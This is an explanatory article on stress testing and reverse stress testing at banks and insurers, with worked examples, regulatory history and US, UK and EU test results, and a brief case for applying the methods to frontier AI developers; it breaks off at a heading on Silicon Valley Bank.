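# Stress testing and reverse stress testing for catastrophic scenarios, from banks and insurers to AI developers

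## What stress tests, reverse stress tests and likelihood scores each do

A stress test estimates what a specified severe scenario would do to a firm. A bank might estimate how much it would lose, and whether it would survive, if house prices fell by a third and unemployment doubled. A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as the bank's collapse, and looks for scenarios that could cause it. Banks and insurers carry out both, partly because regulators require them to. Regulators also set their own tests. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* covers banks, building societies, insurers and central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyer and seller in financial markets.

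Many organisations, in finance and elsewhere, handle most of their risks with a simpler method called likelihood scoring, which rates each risk by its probability and impact, usually in bands, and ranks the results. The choice of method matters little for frequent, moderate risks, but for rare and very severe ones the methods can lead to quite different recommendations, as an example of one risk at a hypothetical bank will show.

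### The bank and its capital

Suppose the bank has lent £8 billion to the owners of offices, shops and warehouses, and also holds mortgages, business loans and government bonds. Most of the money it lends comes from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay. The rest is capital, mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept, which it doesn't have to repay. When borrowers default, the loss reduces capital first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) points out that this works because capital and losses share a unit, so a pound of capital offsets a pound of loss wherever the loss arises.

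Regulators measure the cushion with the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity, by its risk-weighted assets. Safer assets get lower weights, so a government bond may be weighted at 0% and an ordinary business loan at 100%. The invented bank has £6 billion of this capital and £50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its CET1 ratio is 12%. Bankers quote changes in the ratio in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall from 12% to 11% is 100 basis points.

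The risk in question is a collapse in the price of commercial property.

### Likelihood scoring

The bank's risk team rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two. The grid of possible scores is called a risk matrix, or a heat map if it is coloured. At this bank, any risk that scores 8 or more (in bold) gets an owner, a budget and a deadline. Lower-scoring risks go on a list for next year's review.

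| Likelihood | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Moderate | 4 Major | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Almost certain | 5 | **10** | **15** | **20** | **25** |
| 4 Likely | 4 | **8** | **12** | **16** | **20** |
| 3 Possible | 3 | 6 | **9** | **12** | **15** |
| 2 Unlikely | 2 | 4 | 6 | **8** | **10** |
| 1 Rare | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Nobody on the team has lived through a collapse in commercial property, so they rate it rare (1) and catastrophic (5), which gives a score of 1 × 5 = 5. A recurring fault in the card-payment system rates 3 on both scales and scores 3 × 3 = 9. The team funds work on the payment fault and only lists the collapse. Any risk rated rare can score at most 5, which is below the threshold, whether it would cost the bank a tenth of its capital or all of it.

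So the result depends on the likelihood rating, which has the least evidence behind it. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, the body of bank supervisors that sets international standards, addressed this problem. Its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) called estimating the probability of stress events in advance "problematic", because the statistical relationships behind the estimate tend to break down under stress.

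Multiplying factors can also mislead, even when the inputs are proper quantities rather than ratings out of five. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, show this for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions and don't just produce text. One attack on an agent can make a harmful action more likely, harder to undo and wider in its reach. Multiplying separate averages for these three factors then underestimates the expected loss, because the averages don't capture how the bad values occur together. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product. They chose their numbers for illustration, so the size of the gap means little, but the product would be too low wherever the factors rise together.

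### Stress tests

A stress test needs a scenario, which describes a sequence of events and gives values for the quantities that drive losses or harm. The usual standard is "severe but plausible", meaning bad enough to matter and credible enough to act on. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the current international text, uses those words in its definition of an adverse scenario.

The sensitivity test, the simplest relative of the stress test, changes only one factor. The Basel Committee gave the example of raising interest rates by 100, 200 and 300 basis points without asking what event would raise them. The invented bank tests falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in commercial property prices and finds losses of £50 million, £200 million and £600 million. Losses grow faster than prices fall because the owners' own stakes absorb the first part of the fall. The test is quick and useful, but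 it leaves out the tenant bankruptcies and interest rate changes that come with a real slump.

For the full stress test the bank writes a story. Interest rates rise by 200 basis points, companies give up office space, and commercial property falls by 40% over two years while the economy shrinks. The bank then works out its losses with a standard formula from bank regulation:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount outstanding

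In this scenario, a quarter of the property loans default and the bank loses half of what those borrowers owe, so the property loss is 25% × 50% × £8 billion = £1 billion. The bank loses another £0.75 billion on other borrowers, and two years of ordinary earnings bring in £0.5 billion. Its CET1 capital therefore falls by £1.25 billion to £4.75 billion. If risk-weighted assets stay at £50 billion (in practice they would move), the CET1 ratio falls by 250 basis points to 9.5%.

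The hurdle rate, the minimum level of capital that whoever judges the test will accept, determines whether that is a pass. With a hurdle of 7%, this bank passes comfortably.

The stress test turns the risk that scored 5 into a loss in pounds, which a board can compare with the money the firm holds. The test still depends on a judgement about likelihood, because somebody decided that a 40% fall was "plausible" and chose it over a 60% fall. The result doesn't show what a 60% fall would do. CRMPG III's *Containing Systemic Risk*, an August 2008 report from a finance-industry group, also warned that people who find a scenario's assumptions unrealistic or too onerous can dismiss the whole test.

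### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test removes that way out by assuming the failure. It starts from a precisely stated outcome, called the failure endpoint, and works backward. The Basel Committee gives insolvency, illiquidity (running out of ready money) and breaching regulatory ratios as examples.

The invented bank picks a CET1 ratio of 7%. To get there from 12% it must lose £2.5 billion, exactly twice what the stress test produced. Its staff now have to explain how that could happen with the loans and debts the bank has today. They come back with two routes:

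- The slump arrives as before and costs £1.25 billion. Worried by the news, the lenders who fund the bank from month to month decline to renew. To repay them the bank sells £12.5 billion of government bonds, which rising interest rates have left 10% below the price it paid, and it loses another £1.25 billion.
- Half of the property loans default instead of a quarter, because many of the landlords turn out to depend on the same few tenants. The bank recovers only about 44% of what they owe. Property losses alone reach £2.25 billion, and the rest of the slump does the remainder.

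In its stress test, the bank had assumed that its funding would remain available and had treated its landlords as separate borrowers. Neither assumption looked like a risk, so neither was listed in the risk register to be scored.

Both routes end in a shortage of capital, which may be too narrow a definition of failure. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, used a broader one in the first UK rule on reverse stress testing. The text survives in *Reverse stress testing*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over the supervision of banks and insurers. Under this rule, a business plan fails when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business, possibly well before its money runs out. The invented bank could therefore also fail if a rival with a similar loan book collapsed and depositors panicked,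 forcing it to close with its CET1 ratio still close to 12%.

Management actions are the steps a firm says it would take to limit the damage once a scenario is under way, such as selling a business or asking shareholders for money. In the FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, the regulator wanted scenarios in which the business model fails even after every available action. The firm then had to ask what it could strengthen now so that the same events would no longer make it fail. The invented bank might borrow for longer terms, or cap its lending to landlords who share a tenant.

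Firms assess likelihood only at this stage. The UK rule required firms to assess how likely the adverse circumstances were, and to act if the risk of failure was higher than they were willing to bear. The FSA did not insist on a probability; a ranking of the scenarios was enough. A reverse stress test still involves a judgement about likelihood, but the judgement is about a particular chain of events that people can inspect and debate. It is easier to judge whether short-term lenders would stay through a property slump than how often banks like this one collapse. The order matters in practice. Before the crisis, according to the Basel Committee, most senior managers saw little value in this kind of analysis because the event had only a remote chance of happening, so they in effect gave it a likelihood score of 1 and went no further.

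### Where the reverse stress test came from

Financial firms began stress testing voluntarily. Turk (2020), in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies*, traces the practice to the stock market crash of 1987, after which Dennis Weatherstone, the head of JP Morgan, began asking for a "4:15 Report", a daily memo due 15 minutes after the market closed that estimated the most the bank could lose the next day. International rules later required many banks to test themselves. In Turk's account, regulators ran almost no stress tests of their own until the Federal Reserve introduced one as an emergency measure in early 2009.

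Reverse stress testing predates the rule that made it compulsory. According to Brough's *Stress Testing* (2017), a 2005 FSA discussion paper already listed it as a type of stress test, meant to explore a firm's "point of failure". In August 2008, CRMPG III recommended a version that started from a sudden multi-billion-dollar loss and worked backward through a firm's actual positions. The group reasoned that a loss of that size would almost have to involve contagion between firms, which ordinary tests tended to miss.

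In consultation paper CP08/24, which Financial Tech Insider (2009) dates to December 2008, the FSA proposed requiring firms to run reverse stress tests. According to the trade-press report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, the regulator thought firms' existing tests were too weak to prevent another Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. The UK Actuarial Profession's *Response to CP08/24*, written from the insurers' side, called the term "somewhat misleading", but the name stayed in use.

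The FSA published its final rule on reverse stress testing in December 2009 and gave firms 12 months to prepare (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*). The rule took effect for banks, building societies and insurers on 14 December 2010, and for the larger investment firms in March 2011. Each firm had to "test its business plan to failure" and have its senior management or governing body approve the results at least once a year. The FSA wanted firms to find the weak points in their own business models, and said it would not turn the results directly into demands for more capital. The requirement stayed in place after the FSA was abolished, and the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) included it in the guidance for banks.

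In parallel, the Basel Committee published draft principles in January 2009 and final ones that May. The ninth principle was that banks should work out what scenarios could challenge their viability. The committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the whole set. It keeps the definition of a reverse stress test, but its principle on choosing scenarios says only that such tests "can be useful" in helping banks find their core vulnerabilities.

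The argument for applying these methods to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is that their worst failures have little history from which to estimate a probability. Nagaraj and Lee argue that reverse stress testing matters most when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they consider the normal situation with AI agents. They also argue that capital has no equivalent for AI agents, because a reserve can cover a financial loss but can't undo the leak of a stolen dataset, so an AI developer has more reason than a bank to find the causes of a failure beforehand.

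## Running a stress test on a bank or an insurer

Bank stress tests follow much the same steps whoever runs them. The testers choose a scenario and turn it into quarterly or yearly figures for unemployment, prices and interest rates. They estimate the bank's loan losses and income along that path and compare its lowest capital ratio with a minimum. A bank that falls short has to act. Insurers follow similar steps but often start from a single specific event, such as an earthquake in California, and some of those events have never happened.

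### From a story to a capital ratio

The property slump cost the invented bank £1.25 billion over two years. The table below breaks the slump down by year and adds a third year, because the timing of losses matters as well as the total. A bank can fall below the minimum for a year and still be healthy by the end of the test.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% | 7% | 9% | 8% |
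| Commercial property prices | 100 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| Interest rate | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Losses on property loans (£bn) | | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Losses on other loans (£bn) | | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Earnings before losses (£bn) | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CET1 capital (£bn) | 6.00 | 5.50 | 4.75 | 4.85 |
| Risk-weighted assets (£bn) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 |
| **CET1 ratio** | **12.0%** | **10.6%** | **8.8%** | **9.3%** |

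The first three rows are the scenario. Economists usually check them against a model of the economy to make sure they are consistent with each other. It would be hard to learn from a scenario in which unemployment doubles but companies rent as many offices as before.

Turning those rows into losses takes the most work. Suppose a landlord owes the bank £70 million on an office building worth £100 million. After a 40% fall, the building is worth £60 million. That is less than the loan, so no other bank will refinance the debt when it comes due, and the landlord defaults. The building is half empty by then and sells for £35 million in a forced sale, so the bank loses half of the loan. Analysts repeat this for thousands of loans or, more often, for groups of similar loans. For mortgages and credit cards, they use past recessions to estimate how much defaults rise with each extra point of unemployment.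 This works as long as the next recession resembles the old ones.

Income also changes, and it can rise. Higher interest rates increase what borrowers pay the bank, but they also increase what depositors expect and reduce the value of bonds the bank already owns. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that banks earned more interest but gained less on their bonds in its latest test than in the previous year's, because rates fell less in the new scenario.

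Each year's capital is the previous year's plus earnings minus losses (the example ignores taxes and dividends). The capital ratio falls further than it would from the drop in capital alone, because risk-weighted assets also rise. Many large banks weight loans partly by their own ratings of the borrowers, and those ratings get worse in a slump. The ratio's low point is 8.8%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed fixed.

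At a hurdle rate of 7%, the bank needs 7% of £54 billion in year 2, or £3.78 billion. It has £4.75 billion and passes with £0.97 billion to spare. If the hurdle were 10%, it would need £5.4 billion and be £0.65 billion short. It could then issue shares, hold back dividends, sell a business or lend less. All of these are easier before a slump than during one, so a supervisor who finds a shortfall wants the bank to fix it now.

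### The US test of 2009

The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), the emergency test that the Federal Reserve and other US bank supervisors ran in early 2009, followed these steps for 19 banks at once. According to Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015), in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, the US Treasury had to convince the public that banks could survive even a very bad recession to get them lending again, and the test was meant to do this. Bernanke (2009), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that investors were worried by the unusually wide range of possible losses as well as by their likely size.

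The test covered the 19 US-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Supervisors wrote two scenarios, one that followed the consensus forecast and one with a deeper and longer recession. They also gave the banks ranges of loss rates, which in the deeper recession were 7% to 8.5% for first mortgages, 9% to 12% for commercial property loans and 18% to 20% for credit cards. A bank could use a rate outside these ranges if it had evidence to support it.

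The banks sent in their own estimates, and more than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks on the review. They looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, made the banks rerun calculations, and adjusted the results using their own models. By comparing the 19 sets of answers, examiners could see when one bank expected much smaller losses than its rivals on similar loans.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose $599 billion over 2009 and 2010 in the deeper recession. Loan losses alone would reach 9.1% of total loans, a higher rate than in any two-year period since 1920, including the 1930s. Income and reserves would cover $363 billion of the losses, and capital would have to absorb much of the rest.

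Supervisors wanted each bank to end 2010 with common equity, the forerunner of today's CET1, above 4% of risk-weighted assets, and Tier 1 capital, a broader measure that includes some preferred shares, above 6%. Nine banks already had enough. The other ten were short by $185 billion, nearly all of it common equity. Since the end of 2008, those ten had sold assets, converted other capital into common shares and earned more than the scenario assumed, which reduced the shortfall by $110 billion to $75 billion. They had a month to write a plan for closing it and until November to carry it out.

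The banks were to look for private capital first, but Treasury had made what Bernanke called a "firm commitment" to supply the capital if investors would not. It would buy preferred shares that could convert into common equity when a bank needed it.

Without that commitment, the supervisors would have had no way to fill large shortfalls at named banks, and announcing those shortfalls might have started the runs they were trying to prevent. Investors knew this, so they would have suspected that any reassuring result was a cover-up. With the money in place, the supervisors could publish bad news about a bank and explain in the same announcement how the bank would survive it.

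Clark, a Federal Reserve official who worked on the test, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022) that staff had no idea what the results would be, and that planning a favourable outcome would have "massively undermined the credibility" of the exercise. Clark also credited Treasury's capital programme.

Ong and Pazarbasioglu's *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* says that the public must see a crisis test's tester as independent, the scenario must be stringent yet plausible, and the assessments must be simultaneous and comparable across firms. SCAP did well on comparability, but its independence is more debatable because the government already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the banks it was testing.

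No bank used the new programme. GMAC, a car-finance company, did get Treasury capital, but through the rescue fund for the car industry, according to a 2010 speech by the Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo that ForexLive reproduced. The promise may still have been needed, just as deposit insurance prevents runs mostly without paying out. But the government had guaranteed bank debts and injected capital before the test, so nobody can say how much of the recovery in confidence came from SCAP.

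Bernanke acknowledged that the test also left out liquidity, operational and reputational risks. A more basic weakness, according to Tarullo's speech, was that many of the banks couldn't quickly add up their exposures across products and business lines. Without those totals, a bank can make little use of even a good model.

### The US, UK and EU tests today

The Federal Reserve now tests large US banks every year. It runs its own models on data that the banks supply (Federal Reserve, 2026), whereas in 2009 it built its results from the banks' own estimates.

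The 2026 test covered 32 banks. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property by 39% and shares by 58%. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives the combined arithmetic for nine quarters:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Income before losses | 719.0 |
| Minus provisions for loan losses | 634.7 |
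| Minus trading and counterparty losses | 37.1 |
| Minus losses on securities and other items | 46.0 |
| **Profit before tax** | **1.2** |

So the banks roughly break even over the whole period. Yet their combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter, because much of the income comes in later. It then recovers to 12.7%. Every bank stays above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. First Citizens has the lowest ratio, falling from 11.2% to 6.7%.

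Losses depend on the loans as well as on the scenario. House prices fall by almost a third in the 2026 scenario, but the projected loss on first mortgages is only 1.5%. It was 8.8% in SCAP, when banks held large amounts of subprime and other risky mortgages from the housing boom. The projected loss on commercial property loans is 8.8%, close to the 8.5% in SCAP. Credit cards are the largest source of losses in the 2026 test, at $203 billion, or 17.1% of balances.

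The results normally determine how much capital each bank must hold. Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) explains that a bank with larger projected losses gets a larger "stress capital buffer" on top of the minimum. The 2026 results did not change these buffers, because the Federal Reserve had frozen them until 2027 while it revised its models. Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to average results over two years and to invite public comment on scenarios and models every year. How much banks should know about the test in advance remains contentious.

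The Bank of England now runs its main test every other year. The banks make their own projections, as in SCAP, and the Bank of England then challenges and adjusts them. Its 2025 test covered the seven largest UK banks and building societies. In the scenario, the UK economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall by 28% and the central bank's interest rate rises to 8%. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to 11%, and no bank had to raise capital.

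The European Banking Authority also tests banks every two years. Its 2025 test covered 64 banks and used a scenario in which the EU economy shrank by 6.3%. Banks do most of the calculations themselves under common rules, and cannot assume that they would shrink or change their business to limit the damage. In the scenario, they lost a combined €547 billion, and their CET1 ratio fell by 370 basis points to about 12%. The test has no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they tell each bank how much capital it should hold above its requirements. In 2026, the European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk.

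The combined ratio fell by 160 basis points in the US, about 350 in the UK and 370 in the EU. These falls are not directly comparable as measures of how safe the banks are, because the tests use different scenarios and accounting rules and allow different amounts of income. Interest rates fall in the US scenario and rise sharply in the British one, so a bank with a lot of long-dated bonds could do well in the US test and badly in the British one.

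### How insurers test themselves

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, so it is in danger if claims are much larger than it planned for, or if the investments meant to pay for them lose value. A company that insures buildings can go decades without a very bad year and then have one because of a single hurricane.

The main capital rule in the UK and the EU therefore uses a probability, requiring an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one in 200 years. One way to calculate this is to simulate 10,000 versions of the coming year, with storms, fires, lawsuits and market falls arriving at random, and rank them by loss. The 50th worst loss marks the 1-in-200 level, so if it is £800 million, the insurer needs about £800 million of capital. The figure depends heavily on how often bad events happen and coincide in the model, and the insurer has little data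 on either for rare events.

Regulators also require insurers to carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). At least once a year, the board must judge whether the insurer has enough capital for its own risks and business plan, including any risks the standard calculation misses. Stress tests and reverse stress tests are part of that work. A firm might find that it meets the 1-in-200 standard today but wouldn't after two bad hurricane seasons in a row, and that it would struggle to buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) after the first.

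Named events help show where losses would pile up. Lloyd's of London is a market in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, insure large and unusual risks. Lloyd's gives them a common list of Realistic Disaster Scenarios, which has included a hurricane hitting Miami, earthquakes in California and Japan, a collision between two aircraft and a bomb in Manhattan. Lloyd's describes the event and the damage, and each syndicate works out its claims before and after reinsurance. Because the syndicates all use the same event, Lloyd's can add up their results. It might learn that many syndicates are relying on the same few reinsurers to pay for the same hurricane, which no syndicate could have seen from its own books.

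The PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test, planned for May 2026, adds time pressure for general insurers, which cover risks such as property damage, vehicle accidents and liability. In an ordinary test, a firm receives the whole scenario at the start and has months to answer. The regulator designed this one as a live simulation in which firms learn of one event after another and have to report their losses and decisions as they go. An insurer may use up its reinsurance on the first disaster without knowing that a second is coming. The exercise therefore tests whether a firm has enough capital, how quickly it can work out its position, and whether its management actions still work when rivals are trying the same ones. The regulator planned to publish results only for the industry as a whole.

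### A radiological bomb in Atlanta

In 2024 the US Treasury asked insurers what a radiological bomb in Atlanta would cost them. No terrorist has ever set one off in a city. Such a bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so it could make buildings unusable well beyond the blast.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the programme, the federal government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) explains that insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but terrorism has produced too few claims for that. So every year since 2017, Treasury has described a hypothetical attack and had insurers estimate what they would pay. The attack is a new one each year (Federal Register, 2026).

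For Atlanta, insurers received the location and nature of the attack, along with assumptions about deaths, injuries and property damage. Each insurer then had to find its active policies in the affected area and work out what they would pay. Because the attack was radiological, this depended on the terms of each policy as well as the location. Many property policies exclude radiological damage, while workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work, generally has to cover radiological injuries.

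The assumptions can be detailed. In an earlier question, from the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2022 Data Call* (2022), a truck bomb explodes in Miami. Property within 100 metres is a total loss, property between 100 and 200 metres away loses half its value, and the percentage lost keeps falling with distance. The scenario also includes 1,500 deaths and 3,000 injuries among workers. An insurer with $40 million of property in the inner zone and $100 million in the next would have a blast loss of $90 million ($40 million plus half of $100 million), before adding losses from fire damage and injured workers.

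The insurer must then show who would pay. Under the programme, it first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance that the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, provided that losses across the industry exceed $200 million. If the insurer in the example had collected $250 million in such premiums, its deductible would be $50 million. It would pay that plus $8 million of the remaining $40 million, and the government would pay the other $32 million. Private reinsurance might cover some of the insurer's share.

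For Atlanta, the answers came to about $10.1 billion:

| Who pays ($ million) | Larger US insurers | Captive insurers | Non-US insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within the deductible | 3,043 | 286 | 271 | 3,600 |
| Reinsurers, within the deductible | 605 | 3 | 253 | 860 |
| Federal government | 0 | 4,361 | 165 | 4,526 |
| Insurers, above the deductible | 0 | 1,114 | 13 | 1,127 |
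| Reinsurers, above the deductible | 0 | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| **Total** | **3,648** | **5,766** | **730** | **10,144** |

(Some rows and columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Almost all of the government's $4.5 billion would go to captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. A captive may insure very valuable buildings but collect little in premiums, so its deductible is small compared with its possible loss. The larger US insurers would lose $3.6 billion and get nothing from the government, because their losses would stay within their deductibles. Treasury would later recover its money through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders.

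Treasury never asked how likely the attack was, so insurers can't set prices from the $10.1 billion estimate alone. Such an attack would cost an average of about $100 million a year if it came once a century, but about $1 million a year if it came once in 10,000 years. The estimate does show whether insurers could pay and how much would fall on the government, which is useful even if experts disagree about the odds by a factor of a hundred.

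The U.S. Treasury also uses probabilities when a model supplies them. Its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes software that ran 10,000 simulations to estimate average yearly losses from cyber attacks and the losses to expect once in 20 years or once in 1,000 years. The accuracy of those estimates depends on the model's assumptions about how often attacks succeed.

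A specified event avoids that problem, but its result depends on which event Treasury picks. The Las Vegas attack in the 2023 exercise produced losses of about $4.3 billion, compared with only $1.5 billion for the Newark attack in 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets out the latest scenario, an aircraft attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, combined with a cyber attack on a large cloud provider, whose services take a week to recover fully. Insurers put the loss at about $14.6 billion. About $12.9 billion of that came from cyber policies, mainly because businesses far from Virginia would lose income while the cloud was down. This time the larger US insurers would also need about $1.1 billion in federal money.

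All of these totals are probably too low for the events described. Treasury doesn't survey small insurers, and it normally leaves out liability claims because nobody can reasonably predict who would sue whom. Such claims made up an estimated 12% of the losses from the 11 September attacks. The shared assumptions make the insurers' answers comparable, but if Treasury has misjudged how far the damage would spread, every insurer that uses its figures will be wrong in the same direction.

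## Choosing a severe enough scenario, and why banks failed to before 2008

Large banks ran many stress tests before the financial crisis, and the results were nearly all reassuring. The Basel Committee later concluded that the tests had not projected large losses compared with the banks' capital or their actual losses. It found that banks had underestimated how bad a crisis could get and how long it could last.

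### Haldane's diagnosis

In his February 2009 speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's head of financial stability, blamed the failure on disaster myopia, network effects and bad incentives.

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare event that hasn't happened for a long time. Eventually people treat the chance as zero. Haldane argued that risk models had the same fault because banks built them on data from 1998 to 2007, an unusually calm decade. Annual UK economic growth had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in those years, compared with 2.7 points since 1857.

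The severity of a scenario depended heavily on which data a bank used. The FSA required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. In 2007, a bank could meet this requirement by using the UK's worst annual growth in the previous 25 years, which was -1.4%. Over the whole record since 1857, the average 1-in-25-year result was -3.8%, a recession almost three times as deep. The UK economy then shrank by more than 4% in 2009.

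Prices based on the calm decade also understated risk. Haldane estimated that an investor who used that decade to price insurance against UK share prices halving in mid-2007 would have charged only about a tenth of what the long record implied. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves" several days in a row. Under the usual bell curve, even a 7.26-standard-deviation daily loss should happen about once in the age of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong.

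Haldane's second explanation was network effects, meaning losses that spread between firms. A bank's safety depends on the firms it deals with and on the firms they deal with, which it usually can't see. In a crisis, many firms also sell the same assets at once. In its reverse stress test, the invented bank lost £1.25 billion by selling £12.5 billion of bonds at 10% below cost. If its rivals had to sell too and the discount grew to 15%, it would lose almost £1.9 billion. Few banks looked for such combinations of shocks. Haldane cited a 2005 survey by the Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers, in which only a small minority of firms considered how several shocks would affect their balance sheets.

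The evidence on incentives is anecdotal. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA held seminars on stress testing and asked bankers what stresses they normally used. These were very mild. The officials wondered whether the cause was myopia or the difficulty of modelling networks. One banker said that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because if the shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

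One banker's remark can't show how common this attitude was, but Haldane had other evidence that banks weren't using stress tests to make decisions. When officials later asked banks to run a scenario resembling the crisis they were already in, some replied that it would take months. He called stress testing "regulatory camouflage". The trade-press report *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games* adds that, according to the Basel Committee, banks had often ignored the test results.

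Haldane proposed five remedies:

- Public authorities should write extreme scenarios that combine several risks, since they ought to be less prone to myopia than banks.
- All banks should run these common scenarios regularly, so that supervisors can compare results and models.
- Supervisors should feed the banks' responses, such as selling assets and hoarding cash, back into the scenario and run it again.
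- Risk committees should see the results, and executives should explain how they would change their capital and funding plans.
- Banks should give their results to regulators, and there was a case for publishing them too.

He also supported the FSA's proposal for reverse stress tests.

Common scenarios and published results are now normal for large banks, but repeated rounds are harder. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements doubted that repeated rounds would work, because nobody can reliably model how banks will react and banks have reasons to misreport it. They also thought that researchers paid too much attention to links between particular banks. In their view, banks fail together mostly because they hold similar assets and the same frightened lenders withdraw funding from them all.

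The first remedy assumes that officials will choose harsher scenarios than bankers do, but Haldane himself acknowledged that officials had also relied too much on the calm decade.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

US officials had already written a severe scenario into a capital rule. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American mortgages, held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of them by mid-2008. Under a 1992 law, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had to base their capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which applied from 2002.

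*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes the design of OFHEO's stress test. Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of stress, plus 30% for management and operational risks. To set the severity, OFHEO had to find the worst mortgage losses on record in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. It chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It assumed that house prices across the whole country would follow the path they had taken in the West South Central region from 1984 to 1993.

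The scenario assumed that the whole country could do as badly as one of its worst regions, but it was still milder than the real crash. House prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the real crash. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a mortgage, so the scenario was mild when the newest loans were most at risk.

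The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also out of date. OFHEO estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In the old data, a borrower with a loan above 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan below 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio was 16. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the actual house prices and interest rates, it put the two-year default rate in late 2007 at about 0.5%, while the real rate was about 2%.

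Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame and colleagues then reran the credit part of the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business. The legal minimum capital for guaranteeing mortgages was 0.45% of their value. The table shows when estimated losses would have passed that level:

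| Default model | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

With OFHEO's scenario and model, the warning would have come in the same quarter as the rescue. Improving either the scenario or the model alone would have brought it forward by only about three quarters, while improving both would have brought it forward by about two years. Running a harsher scenario through an old model may therefore help much less than expected.

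Even the improved test was seriously flawed because it counted only the loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. The improved test implied that both companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues found implausible. OFHEO had considered including new loans, but it would have had to guess how many the companies would make and how risky they would be.

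Frame and colleagues don't think a scenario milder than the eventual crisis proves a test was bad. Holding enough capital to survive any imaginable crash could cost more than it is worth. They are more critical of the assumption that house prices would rise and of the failure to update the model. Changes were slow because OFHEO had published every equation so that anyone could reproduce the results, and the companies had enough influence in Congress to threaten OFHEO's budget.

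### Silicon Valley Bank

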